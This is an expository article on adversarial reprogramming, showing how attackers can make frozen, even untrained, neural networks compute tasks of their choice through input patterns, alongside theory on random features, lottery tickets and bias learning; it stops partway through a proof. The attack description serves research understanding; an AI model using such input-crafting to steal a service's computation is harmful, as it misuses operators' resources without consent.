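# What untrained, randomly initialised neural networks can be made to do, and how attackers could repurpose them

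## Untrained networks and how an attacker repurposes a network through its input

An untrained neural network is one whose weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, still have the random values they started with. In *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, Englert and Lazić (2022) got six untrained image networks to classify handwritten digits. Most of the networks reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Englert and Lazić combined every digit image with the same pattern of coloured pixels and adjusted only that pattern, leaving the weights random.

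Adversarial reprogramming makes a network perform a task of someone else's choice by changing only its input and how its output is read. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) introduced it as an attack in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, with the theft of computing resources as the most direct threat. Customers of a company that runs an image classifier as a service could attempt the attack because they choose the inputs, even though the company controls the weights. Companies have little reason to offer an untrained network as a service, so the 2022 result threatens no product directly. It does provide a clean test of where the attacker's new ability comes from, because an untrained network has learned nothing that the attacker could reuse.

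### Weights, layers and random starting values

A feed-forward network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of the previous layer's outputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. For a whole layer, this is z = Wx + b, where x is the list of incoming numbers, W the table of weights and b the list of biases. Each unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function to its sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would only compute weighted sums of its inputs plus constants, which a single layer could also do. An image classifier takes pixel values as input and produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer.

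For their proofs, Englert and Lazić use a small network of this type with k hidden units:

N(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x)

Here each w_j is a list of d weights, one per input number, and w_j·x is the weighted sum. They draw every entry of w_j from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and set each a_j to +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. With this scaling, an input of length √d gives every hidden unit a sum of typical size 1, however large d is, so signals don't become too large or too small. Elsayed and colleagues suggested poor scaling as one possible explanation for their own bad results with untrained networks.

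Ordinary training also starts from random weights. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, explains that if all hidden units started with equal weights, they would stay equal. Training then changes the weights step by step to reduce a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of labelled examples. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing each weight raises the loss, and gradient descent moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. Backpropagation is the standard algorithm for computing the gradient. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights, but according to *Growing Neural Networks* (2025), it often finds good ones in practice.

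Backpropagation can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels as well as the weights, so one can hold the weights fixed and train the image instead.

### The definition

Write f for the target network and g for the function the attacker wants to compute, on inputs x̃ that may look nothing like the ones f was built for. Elsayed and colleagues add two maps. The input map h_f converts x̃ into something f accepts and mixes in the adversarial program θ, a block of numbers that is the same for every x̃. The label mapping h_g translates the outputs of f into answers to the attacker's task. The attacker looks for a θ such that

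h_g( f( h_f(x̃; θ) ) ) = g(x̃)

for as many x̃ as possible.

In the standard example, f takes a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels and sorts it into one of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker wants to classify digits from MNIST, a standard set of scanned handwriting in which each image is 28 × 28 pixels. The digit goes in the middle, and the program fills the surrounding 49,392 pixels in each colour channel. The attacker draws up the label mapping, a short list, in advance. In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021), "0" corresponds to the tench class and "1" to the goldfish class, so the attacker reads an output of goldfish as a 1. The pairing can be arbitrary, and in an untrained network the 1,000 outputs have no meaning yet, so Englert and Lazić used the first ten.

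Both maps have to be simple and need little computation, or the definition becomes empty. An attacker whose input map already contained a working digit classifier could encode the answer in the image and would have no use for f. Any claim of success therefore depends partly on how much computation the two maps are allowed. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, allows the "output alignment" to be either a fixed list of labels or a full linear layer that the user fits to data. Allowing a fitted layer is considerably more generous, because the layer can do some of the classifying itself.

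The survey's general definition covers several ways of steering a frozen network through its input, including pixel patterns, learned prompts and worked examples placed in a chatbot's context. The definition applies to pre-trained networks and assumes that the new task can fit into features the network has already learned. The untrained networks of 2022 fit the formula above but don't meet this assumption, because they have no learned features.

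### Neighbouring ideas

The best-known attack through the input is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make the model err. The method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, then moves every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down, whichever raises the loss. This causes one error on one image, and each new image needs its own calculation.

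Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that an attacker does not need to calculate a new perturbation for each image. They found single small patterns that change the predicted label of most natural images, including, for two of their networks, more than 90% of images that had not been used to find the pattern. An adversarial program is also one pattern applied to all inputs, and Zheng and colleagues analyse it as a universal perturbation, but it has to meet much stricter demands. A universal perturbation succeeds whenever the label changes, even if most images end up with the same few labels, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found. A program for classifying digits has to send ten kinds of image to ten different classes. The stolen computation is useful only if the program also does this for new images whose correct answer the attacker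 does not have. However, the program does not have to be small or inconspicuous.

Like reprogramming, transfer learning reuses a network for a second task, but the user has a copy of the network and can change its weights or train a new classifier on top. An attacker who reprograms a network can do neither.

Computer security has older, related ideas. In parasitic computing, one machine sends web servers messages built so that a server's routine error check passes only if the message encodes a correct solution to a logic puzzle. A reply then means that the puzzle is solved, and the server has done the arithmetic without its owner's knowledge. A "weird machine", a term that Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* traces to a 2009 talk, is a part of a target system that an attacker can program through crafted inputs. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011), in *Exploit Programming*, give the example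 of a common text-printing function with an obscure option that writes the length of the printed text into memory. An attacker who controls the formatting text gains an unintended "write to memory" instruction. Bratus and colleagues treat a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target already contained such a machine. A working adversarial program can be read the same way, as proof that the frozen network can compute g. The analogy is limited, as Elsayed and colleagues point out, because the adversarial program runs only inside the network's own arithmetic and gives no access to the host computer.

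### Why a purely linear model cannot be reprogrammed

Linear models lack this flexibility. Suppose a model's output is v·x + u·θ, where x is the attacker's data, θ is the program, and v and u are fixed weights. Because u·θ does not contain x, a given program adds the same constant to the output for every input and leaves v·x unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues conclude that a program can push a linear model towards one class or another but cannot change how it processes the input.

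In a toy example, an attacker wants to tell apart two images of two pixels each, A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1). The program is a pair of numbers (θ₁, θ₂), one added to each pixel, and all weights are frozen at 1. The linear model computes (x₁ + θ₁) + (x₂ + θ₂), and the second model computes ReLU(x₁ + θ₁) + ReLU(x₂ + θ₂).

| Program (θ₁, θ₂) | Linear model, A and B | With ReLU, A and B |
|---|---|---|
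| (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| (0, −1) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the linear model, A and B always get the same output, so no label mapping can separate them. With the ReLU, the program (0, −1) sets the second unit to zero for both images, so the output depends only on the first pixel and distinguishes A from B. The program (−1, 0) sets the first unit to zero instead, so only the second pixel counts. The weights are the same in every row, so the program determines which function the network computes. It can do this only because it is combined with the data inside a nonlinearity.

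The attack can still appear to work if v happens to rank the inputs in the order the attacker needs, because a constant shift can then put the dividing line in the right place. But the attacker cannot change the ranking in a linear model.

Adversarial examples, by contrast, do not require nonlinearity. An attacker can easily shift a linear model's output far enough to cause an error, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the phenomenon to networks being too close to linear. The two attacks therefore rely on different properties, so a network that resists one may not resist the other.

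Zheng and colleagues study reprogramming by approximating the loss as a linear function of the program, which is consistent with the network itself needing to be nonlinear. To first order, the best program lowers the loss by the sum of the absolute values of the components of the average gradient over all examples, so reprogramming should work well when the gradients from different examples agree. In a linear model with two classes, examples of one class pull the shared constant up and examples of the other pull it down, so the gradients cancel once the constant is about right. Nonlinearity is necessary for reprogramming but does not guarantee it. In the same study, a small convolutional network trained on handwritten Chinese digits could not be reprogrammed to classify MNIST digits despite careful tuning.

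### What "without training" means

The network that classifies digits in the 2022 result is untrained, but the attacker usually has to train the program. In Zheng and colleagues' procedure, the program starts blank. The attacker adds it to each image in a batch of labelled images and computes how changing each pixel of the frame would affect the loss. They then average these effects over the batch, move each pixel one fixed step in the direction that reduces the loss, and clip its value to the permitted range. The attacker repeats this over many batches and keeps the version of the program with the lowest loss.

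Englert and Lazić ran a similar loop with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on 60,000 labelled digits. Twenty passes through the data took 30 to 90 minutes on a desktop computer with two graphics cards. They prepared the networks in one respect, by using 50 images of random noise to set the stored means and variances with which the layers rescale their signals. They froze these values before showing the networks any digits. For most of their networks, the program was a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 adjustable numbers, whereas a plain linear classifier for the same digits needs 7,850. The comparison shows that an attacker has room to put a lot of information into the program, but it does not prove that the program itself does the classifying.

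Once an attacker has found the program, using it takes almost no extra computation. The attacker adds it to each new image and looks up the network's output in the label mapping. Finding the program takes much more computation, and the usual method also requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the weights, because it backpropagates through them. An attacker with query-only access can only send inputs and read outputs, and so has to work out useful changes to the program from many queries.

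In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) calculate their equivalent of the program without optimisation, by solving systems of linear equations. The equations contain the network's weights and sample values of the target function, so the information about the task still comes from outside the network.

### Transformers and soft prompts

Hsu and Lai study a transformer, the design behind large language models, in which the counterpart of the coloured frame is a soft prompt. A transformer turns each token of its input (roughly a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then combines these vectors through an operation called attention. For each position, the network computes a score against every position in the sequence, converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and uses those shares to take a weighted average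 of vectors derived from all the positions. A soft prompt is a sequence of freely chosen vectors placed in front of the input, which need not correspond to any words. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) learned such prompts by backpropagation from labelled examples while the language model stayed frozen, much as an attacker learns a frame of pixels. With one prompt vector p and one input vector x, attention at the input's position gives α·V(p) + (1 − α)·V(x), where V is a fixed linear map and the share α depends on both p and x. The prompt and the data therefore interact in a way that the linear model does not allow. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes the same effect for a closely related method, in which the added vectors re-weight the original output and contribute a shift that varies with the input.

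### Network, program or both

When Elsayed and colleagues tried their attack on untrained networks in 2018, it mostly failed, and they could not tell why. There may have been no good program for those networks, or the optimiser may have failed to find one. The first possibility concerns expressivity, which is whether a suitable setting of the adjustable part exists, and the second concerns trainability, which is whether an optimiser can reach it. They had some reason to expect expressivity, since earlier theory had shown that the number of distinct output patterns along a single line through input space can grow exponentially with a network's depth. A successful experiment establishes both expressivity and trainability for the network and task tested, while a proof that a program exists establishes only expressivity, and a failed experiment leaves both questions open.

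Even when the program works, it is unclear whether the ability lies in the network, in the program, or only in the two together. The random weights contain no information about digits, and the program, which is identical for every image, contains no information about which digit is in the middle of the frame. One explanation is that a large random network already computes so many different quantities from its input that some are bound to be useful, and the program only selects them. Another is that the program specifies the task, and the network is generic machinery that would serve equally well for any other task, much as a processor can run any software. The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as the network grows, as the program shrinks, or as training replaces the random weights with learned ones.

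## Theorems on what frozen random weights can express

Adversarial reprogramming freezes a network's weights and adjusts its input. A larger and mostly older body of theory freezes random weights and adjusts something else: the readout (the output weights, which combine the hidden units' values into an answer), a mask that deletes chosen weights or units, or the biases. For each of these, there are proofs that a wide enough random network can approximate a large class of functions, but the required width varies enormously.

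### Adjusting the readout

In the earliest neural networks, according to *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, a 2008 paper by Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht, the bottom layer consisted of randomly connected "associator units". *Optimization of randomized neural networks for transfer operator approximation* (2026) gives the modern form for one hidden layer:

f(x) = W_o·σ(Wx + b)

Here σ is the fixed nonlinear function, W and b keep their random values, and the user fits only the output weights W_o. The hidden values σ(Wx + b) for each input do not change during fitting, so fitting W_o is a linear problem, much like ordinary regression, and needs no backpropagation. Each hidden value is a random feature, a function of the input that does not depend on the task.

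Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), used such features to speed up kernel methods. A kernel k(x, y) is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. A kernel method classifies a new input by comparing it with stored training examples, which becomes very slow when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Rahimi and Recht replaced the comparisons with a short list of random features z(x) for each input, chosen so that

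k(x, y) ≈ z(x)·z(y) = (1/D)·[cos(ω₁·(x − y)) + … + cos(ω_D·(x − y))]

To build z(x), they draw D random vectors ω_j and compute the cosine and sine of each ω_j·x. Multiplying the features of x by those of y and adding each cosine and sine pair gives cos(ω_j·(x − y)), because cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b = cos(a − b). By Bochner's theorem, any suitably scaled kernel k(x, y) that depends only on x − y is exactly the average of cos(ω·(x − y)) over some probability distribution for ω. For the Gaussian kernel, that distribution is also Gaussian.

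Each random vector therefore gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of the kernel, and averaging many estimates reduces the noise. For a fixed pair of inputs, the probability that the average over D vectors is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−Dε²/2), so about 1,060 vectors are enough to keep the error below 0.1 with 99% probability. Keeping the error below ε for all pairs in a bounded region requires more vectors, on the order of (d/ε²)·log(1/ε) for d-dimensional inputs.

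On a data set of 522,000 examples about forest cover, a linear classifier on random features reached an error rate of 2.2% after 25 minutes of computation, while an exact kernel method took 44 hours to reach the same error rate. These features record which cell each input falls into when random grids are laid over the input space. Random cosines and sines had an error rate of 11.6% on the same task. The choice of random features therefore affects accuracy, even though none of them are learned from the data.

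The 2008 paper drops the kernel and allows any bounded feature φ(x; w) with random parameters w. Suppose the target function is a weighted combination of all possible features, f*(x) = ∫ α(w)·φ(x; w) dw. If p(w) is the distribution from which the features come, one can rewrite the integral as an average over random draws:

f*(x) = average over w ~ p of [α(w)/p(w)]·φ(x; w)

So the target is the mean of a random quantity, and the average of K draws approaches it. If the ratio |α(w)/p(w)| never exceeds a constant C, the typical error is at most about C/√K, so quadrupling the number of features halves this bound. Rahimi and Recht also show that, with m training examples, the fitted classifier's expected loss exceeds the best in this class by at most a multiple of C·(1/√K + 1/√m), with high probability. In their experiments, random features came close to the accuracy of Adaboost, which selects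 its features carefully. They needed more features than Adaboost but took a tenth to a thousandth of the time.

The difficulty is all in C, which compares how heavily the target relies on a feature with how often the random draw produces that feature. C can be extremely large. Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2019 that to approximate even a single ReLU unit with random features on Gaussian inputs, the number of features or the size of the output weights may have to grow exponentially with the input dimension. A trained network needs only one unit. However, the hard cases in that proof have biases as large as the fourth power of the dimension, as Ferré, Giroire and colleagues point out in *Structured vs. Unstructured Pruning* (2026). The proof therefore doesn't settle how hard it is to approximate units with more ordinary biases.

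In the most recent work, *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, He, Lao and colleagues (2026) study how quickly error falls as more of a network's hidden units are made trainable and the rest stay random. They derive an upper bound on the error that depends on how badly the random units suit the target functions. In one example, with five-dimensional inputs and a poorly matched initialisation scale, a random unit is worth about 1/68 of a trainable one in their formula. Making only 4.1% of the units trainable then achieves 90% of the improvement that full training would bring. The bound assumes that the trainable units end up well placed, and doesn't show that gradient descent will place them well. But in most of the networks they trained, some with 15 layers, making the first units trainable also brought large gains, and making more trainable brought small ones.

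Two other research traditions use the same idea under different names. An extreme learning machine is a layered network with random hidden units and a fitted readout. *On high probability of universal approximation in random basis expansions* (2026) cites work from the 1990s on such networks. Reservoir computing applies the idea to recurrent networks, which feed their hidden values back in at the next time step and so retain traces of earlier inputs. The feedback weights stay random, and the user fits only the readout. Jaeger and Haas used this method in 2004 to predict chaotic systems.

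### Adjusting a mask

One can also delete some of the random weights and leave the rest unchanged, instead of fitting new output weights. Frankle and Carbin proposed the original lottery ticket hypothesis in 2018: a large random network contains a small subnetwork that can be trained on its own to match the accuracy of the full trained network. In the strong version, the subnetwork does the task without any training.

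*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple reason to expect this. Let q be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork has weights close to those of a good trained network. If there are S subnetworks, the probability that none is close enough is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero because S grows extremely fast with width. The formula requires the subnetworks to be independent, and most share weights, but the argument works for the many subnetworks in a wide network that have no weights in common.

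They also built an algorithm, edge-popup, to find good subnetworks. It gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example the top 30%. It raises a connection's score when the connection's signal pushes the receiving unit's input in the direction that would reduce the loss. It also updates the scores of deleted connections, so they can return. The weights never change, including those in the first and last layers.

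On ImageNet, the results were as follows. ResNet-34 and Wide ResNet-50 are standard image classifiers of different sizes.

| Network | Weights in use | Values of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | trained | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | trained | 78.1% |
| Subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | random signs, constant size within each layer | 73.3% |
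| Subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 | 20.6 million | random, Gaussian | 67.95% |

With random signs, the best subnetwork matched a trained network of about its own size, but not the trained version of the large network that contained it. Part of this ability came from choosing which weights to keep. Specifying which 30% of the 69 million weights to keep takes about 61 million bits, or 7.6 megabytes, and Ramanujan and colleagues found those bits by optimising on labelled images for 100 passes through the data. In their smaller experiments, keeping all the weights gave random outputs, and the best subnetworks kept between 30% and 70% of them, the range where the number of possible subnetworks is largest.

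*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for any target ReLU network with l layers and weights within certain limits, a sufficiently wide random network with 2l layers contains, with high probability, a subnetwork that approximates the target. The subnetwork's output differs from the target's by at most ε on every input vector with norm at most 1, and its number of weights is within a constant factor of the target's.

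The proof imitates one weight at a time, using two random units for each. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.6. Since 0.6x = ReLU(0.6x) − ReLU(−0.6x), the proof needs only one random unit for positive inputs and another for negative ones. A unit with incoming weight 0.75 and outgoing weight 0.8 computes 0.8·ReLU(0.75x), which is 0.6x when x is positive and zero otherwise. A unit with incoming weight −2/3 and outgoing weight −0.9 gives 0.6x when x is negative and zero otherwise. The mask deletes all other connections into these two units. The probability that a random unit is close enough is around ε/d, so a layer with many more than d/ε units very probably contains suitable ones. Repeating this for every weight in every layer gives the full network, with two random layers for each target layer.

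Looking for a single random weight close to each target weight leaves most of the random weights unused. In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) instead approximate each target weight with a sum of several random weights. Twenty random numbers have about a million subsets, each with its own sum, and every further number doubles the count. The number of random weights needed for an error of ε therefore grows only with log(1/ε). Malach and colleagues' proof required a random network wider than the target by a factor on the order of d⁴l², where d is now the target's width. Pensia and colleagues reduced this to log(dl). For a target with 100 units per layer and 10 layers, and ignoring constants, the factor falls from ten billion to about seven. *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) states the result in terms of size: a random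 network with m weights contains approximations of every target network with up to about m/log₂(1/ε) weights.

Pensia and colleagues also proved that the logarithm is close to the best possible for networks of constant depth, and later work has mostly extended the result to other kinds of network. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved it for attention and for transformers without normalisation layers. Attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices, so masking two random matrices can approximate that product directly, without extra layers. Kumar, Bucarelli and Natale (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Quantized and Continuous Strong Lottery Tickets*, extended the result to weights stored with a limited number of bits, as they are on real hardware. For weights with precision δ, their result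 requires a width on the order of d·log(1/δ), and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially, compared with only polynomially in the previous result for such weights.

The random weights don't even need to vary in size. According to *Finding Everything within Random Binary Networks* (2021), a mask on a network whose weights are all +1 or −1 can approximate any target network, if the random network is wider and deeper than the target by a polylogarithmic factor. The random signs contain nothing specific to any task, so here the mask must supply everything that distinguishes one target from another.

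Masks that can only delete whole units are much weaker. Malach and colleagues showed that, for networks with one hidden layer, deleting units is equivalent to fitting a readout on random features, up to a polynomial difference in width, so both methods have the same trouble with single ReLU units. Ferré and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on large biases. To match one ReLU unit without a bias to within ε, a random network with fixed output weights needs on the order of d/ε hidden units if the mask deletes whole units (or exponentially many in d, if that is fewer). If the mask can delete individual weights, d·log(d/ε) units are enough. Reducing the error by a factor of 1,000 multiplies the first requirement by 1,000 but adds only a fixed number of units per input dimension to the second.

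### Adjusting the biases

Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, freeze all the weights, including the output weights, and adjust only the biases, which are the constants added inside each hidden unit. Their theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, weights drawn uniformly between −R and R, and an activation function such as ReLU that is zero below some threshold. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, any error ε and any failure probability δ, there is a width at which, with probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of biases brings the random network within ε of the function.

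1. Find a small network that does the task. By the classical universal approximation theorems, some ordinary network with n hidden units comes within ε/2 of the target function.
2. Shrink its parameters until they fit inside the range from −R to R. For a ReLU network, one can divide every parameter by a whole number c and use c² copies of each unit. The output stays the same, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c.
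3. Draw random units until a near copy appears. Divide the wide random network into separate blocks with as many units as the small network. Each block has some tiny probability r of matching all the small network's parameters closely enough to add at most ε/2 to the error. The probability that none of B blocks matches is (1 − r)^B, which approaches zero as B grows.
4. Silence the other units. The inputs and weights have a limited size, so a sufficiently negative bias keeps a unit's sum below zero for every input, and ReLU then outputs zero. Only the matching block still affects the answer.

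In this proof, the biases act only as switches, and the matching block even keeps its initial random biases. This seems to support the view that the random network already contains the solution and the adjustable part only selects it.

In this construction, however, selecting a solution takes as much information about the task as specifying it directly. Suppose the target is a small network with one input, three hidden units and one output, which has nine parameters, and each random parameter has a one in ten chance of being close enough. A block then matches with probability one in a billion, so the random network needs around a billion blocks. Pointing to one of them takes about 30 bits, as does writing down the nine parameters to the same precision.

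The example also shows why the widths in the proof are so large. Williams and colleagues calculated that their bound requires 8.34 × 10¹² hidden units to match a network with three hidden units, with each parameter accurate to 0.05 and a 10% chance of failure. They say the proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude and should be read as a proof of existence.

Their experiments needed far less. They used one random network with 32,000 hidden units for seven image tasks: ordinary handwritten digits, items of clothing, cursive Japanese characters, and characters from the Kannada, Ethiopic, Vai and Osmanya scripts. Every task had ten classes and images of 28 × 28 pixels. They changed only the biases between tasks, adjusting about 32,000 numbers for each, compared with about 25 million in a fully trained network of the same size. Accuracy was similar to the fully trained network's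 on most tasks and significantly worse only on the Japanese characters.

The ratio of 32,000 to 25 million is less impressive than it looks, because a fully trained network doesn't need to be that wide. One with 32,000 parameters would have only about 40 hidden units. Williams and colleagues compared bias learning with full training on the clothing images, using the same number of trained parameters for each. Bias learning did better when that number was very small and slightly worse when it was large. They suggest that performance may depend on how many parameters are trained, regardless of whether they are weights or biases. If so, the random weights make the biases useful but do not replace the information that training has to supply.

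Williams and colleagues also tested whether trained biases work as switches. On handwritten digits, with the same 10,000 random hidden units, learned biases reached 93.4% accuracy and a learned mask over whole units reached 91.9%. The mask kept about 4,500 units. After bias learning, about 6,200 units varied noticeably from image to image, and removing the others lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The sets of units the two methods chose were more similar than chance but less similar than those from two runs of mask learning. So the biases do silence some units, but they also make finer adjustments that a mask cannot. Because of these adjustments, Ferré and colleagues' lower bound applies to step 4 of the proof and not to bias learning in general.

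Whether training the biases works also depends on the distribution of the random weights. Williams and colleagues proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks over finite stretches of time, then trained the biases of a recurrent network with 675 hidden units to produce a particular oscillation. Training succeeded only when the scale of the random feedback weights was above a critical value. Fully trained networks with the same number of adjustable parameters succeeded at every scale tested, because training could correct the weights. An attacker who can change only the biases can't correct badly scaled weights in this way.

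### What "universal" means

Under a universal approximation theorem, for every function in a stated class and every error ε, there is a width and a setting of the adjustable part that brings the network within ε of the function. The width can depend on both the function and ε, and no particular frozen network is universal. For example, masking the units of a network with 10,000 hidden units can produce at most 2^10,000 different functions, while a continuous class contains infinitely many. Biases can vary continuously, but adjusting them also has limits. If the input is a single number, the graph of a network with one layer of m ReLU units has at most m bends, whatever its biases, so the network cannot closely follow a function with many more large swings than that.

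The theorems also leave open how to find the right setting. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the best mask, because such an algorithm would also solve the general problem of training small networks, which is known to be hard. Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody has the proofs' target network in practice, and that identifying it is itself NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Still, the successes of edge-popup and bias learning show that gradient methods often find good settings, as they do in ordinary training.

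The mask and bias proofs also assume that the target is known at every input, whereas someone with a real task has a limited number of labelled examples and wants correct answers on new ones. Only Rahimi and Recht's 2008 result includes the error that comes from having limited data, in the term 1/√m.

A universality theorem for random networks shows that, given enough width, a network with frozen random weights and an adjustable part can approximate any continuous function, as a fully trained network can. The theorem covers the random weights and the adjustable part together, so it doesn't show that the random weights contribute much of the solution. The readout results are more informative on this point, because a readout is linear and the random features have to provide all the nonlinearity.

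### What an outside attacker can adjust

A customer who can only send inputs to a deployed model normally has no control over the output weights, the biases or any mask, because these are stored with the model on the company's computers. If the service returns a score for every class, the customer can fit a linear layer to those scores, but this is weaker than fitting a readout to the hidden units, because there are usually far more hidden units than classes.

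Changing the input can have some of the same effect as changing the biases. A constant pattern in the input adds a constant to the sum inside each first-layer unit, as a bias would, but one pattern changes all the units together and cannot produce every combination of biases. In a transformer, the user can also adjust a soft prompt, which acts through attention.

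## The proof that a random two-layer network can be reprogrammed, and that training can prevent it

Englert and Lazić proved the first theorem about adversarial reprogramming, which states that an attacker can reprogram a random two-layer network to almost perfect accuracy on a family of simple tasks. The proof uses the fact that a pattern in the input can produce any combination of first-layer biases if the network has no more hidden units than input numbers. They also proved that, for two-layer networks of any width, a certain kind of long training can make such attacks fail.

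### The network and the task

The network is the small random one described at the start, N(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a_k·ReLU(w_k·x), with d input numbers, k hidden units and no biases of its own.

The adversarial task is like telling a black-and-white image from its negative when both are noisy. Let φ be a pattern of d numbers, each either +1/√d or −1/√d. The class labelled +1 is centred at ρφ and the class labelled −1 at −ρφ. To produce an example, one picks a class at random, starts from its centre and flips the sign of each coordinate independently with probability 1/2 − τ. Flipping signs does not change length, so every input has length ρ. There is no noise when τ = 1/2, and the examples become pure noise as τ approaches 0. Englert and Lazić adapted this "Bernoulli" task from a 2018 paper by Schmidt and colleagues. It was inspired by MNIST, because most pixels in a scanned digit are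 almost fully black or white.

When τ = 0.1, each coordinate agrees with its class centre 60% of the time, so a single coordinate is weak evidence of the class. But with d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a classifier that checks whether most coordinates agree with φ misclassifies fewer than one example in a million. The task is therefore easy for anyone who knows φ, and the best classifier is linear, since it only checks whether φ·x is positive.

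### Turning off the unhelpful units

Adding a program p to the input x changes the sum inside unit j from w_j·x to w_j·x + w_j·p, so the program acts on that unit as a bias of w_j·p. Englert and Lazić choose the biases they want, then find a program that produces them.

1. Sort the units. Unit j is helpful if a_j·(w_j·φ) is positive. A helpful unit either responds to the centre of class +1 and raises the output, or responds to the centre of class −1 and lowers it. An unhelpful unit does the opposite. As the weights are random, each unit is helpful with probability 1/2.
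2. Choose the biases. The list p′ contains 0 for every helpful unit and −√(d/u) for every unhelpful one, where u is the number of unhelpful units. As in the proof for bias learning, a strong negative bias silences a unit, though here only for most inputs.
3. Solve the linear equations Wp = p′ for p, where the rows of W are w₁ to w_k.

A network with three inputs and three units illustrates the steps, with round numbers instead of random ones. The units have weights (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, −1) and output weights +1, −1 and −1. The class centres are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). Without a program, the network outputs −1 for both centres, so it gets class +1 wrong.

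Unit 2 causes the error. It responds strongly to (1, 1, 1) but has a negative output weight, so it is unhelpful, while units 1 and 3 are helpful. With d = 3 and u = 1, the bias for unit 2 should be −√3, or about −1.73. Its weight on the second input is 2, so the program has to add −1.73/2, or about −0.87, to the second input and nothing to the others.

| Input | Program | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
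|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | none | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 − 2 − 0 = −1 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | none | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, −0.87, 0) | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 1 − 0.27 − 0 = +0.73 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | (0, −0.87, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 − 0 − 1 = −1 |

With the program, both outputs have the right sign, but noise still causes errors in such a small network. If each coordinate flips with probability 10%, the program raises accuracy from 46% to 82%, while a majority vote over the three coordinates would reach 97%.

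A larger network copes better because the errors of its units partly cancel out. Each unhelpful unit still responds to a few inputs, and each helpful unit sees mostly noise, since a typical input has a cosine of only about 2τ with φ. But the small useful parts of the helpful units' responses all push the output in the right direction, while the noise in them does not. Englert and Lazić turn this into a bound. If y is the correct label, the answer is right when y·N(x + p) is positive. With probability at least (1 − C₁γ)(1 − δ),

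y·N(x + p) > ρ·√(k/d)·[C₂τ − C₃·exp(−d²/(2kρ²)) − C₄·√(ln(1/γ)/k) − C₅·√(ln(1/δ)/d)]

provided that 2dτ² is at least ln(1/δ). (Their bound has a further factor that makes the second term smaller.) The first term is the useful signal. The second is what still leaks through from the unhelpful units, and the last two allow for unlucky draws of the weights and of the input. C₁ to C₅ are fixed constants, and γ and δ are failure probabilities that one can make as small as one likes if the network and its input are large enough.

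The constants make the bound weak at realistic sizes. C₂ is about 0.16 and C₄ about 4.8, so with τ = 0.1 the bound guarantees 90% accuracy only for networks with at least about 300,000 hidden units. The input must then also contain at least 300,000 numbers, about twice as many as a 224 × 224 colour image. Even without noise, the bound requires about 12,000 units. Much smaller networks may also work, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

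### Why the network can be no wider than its input

Step 3 requires a solution to Wp = p′. This system has k equations, one for each hidden unit, and d unknowns, one for each input number. If k is at most d, the random rows of W are linearly independent with probability 1, so a solution exists for every p′. The attacker then has the same control over the first layer as someone who can edit its biases directly.

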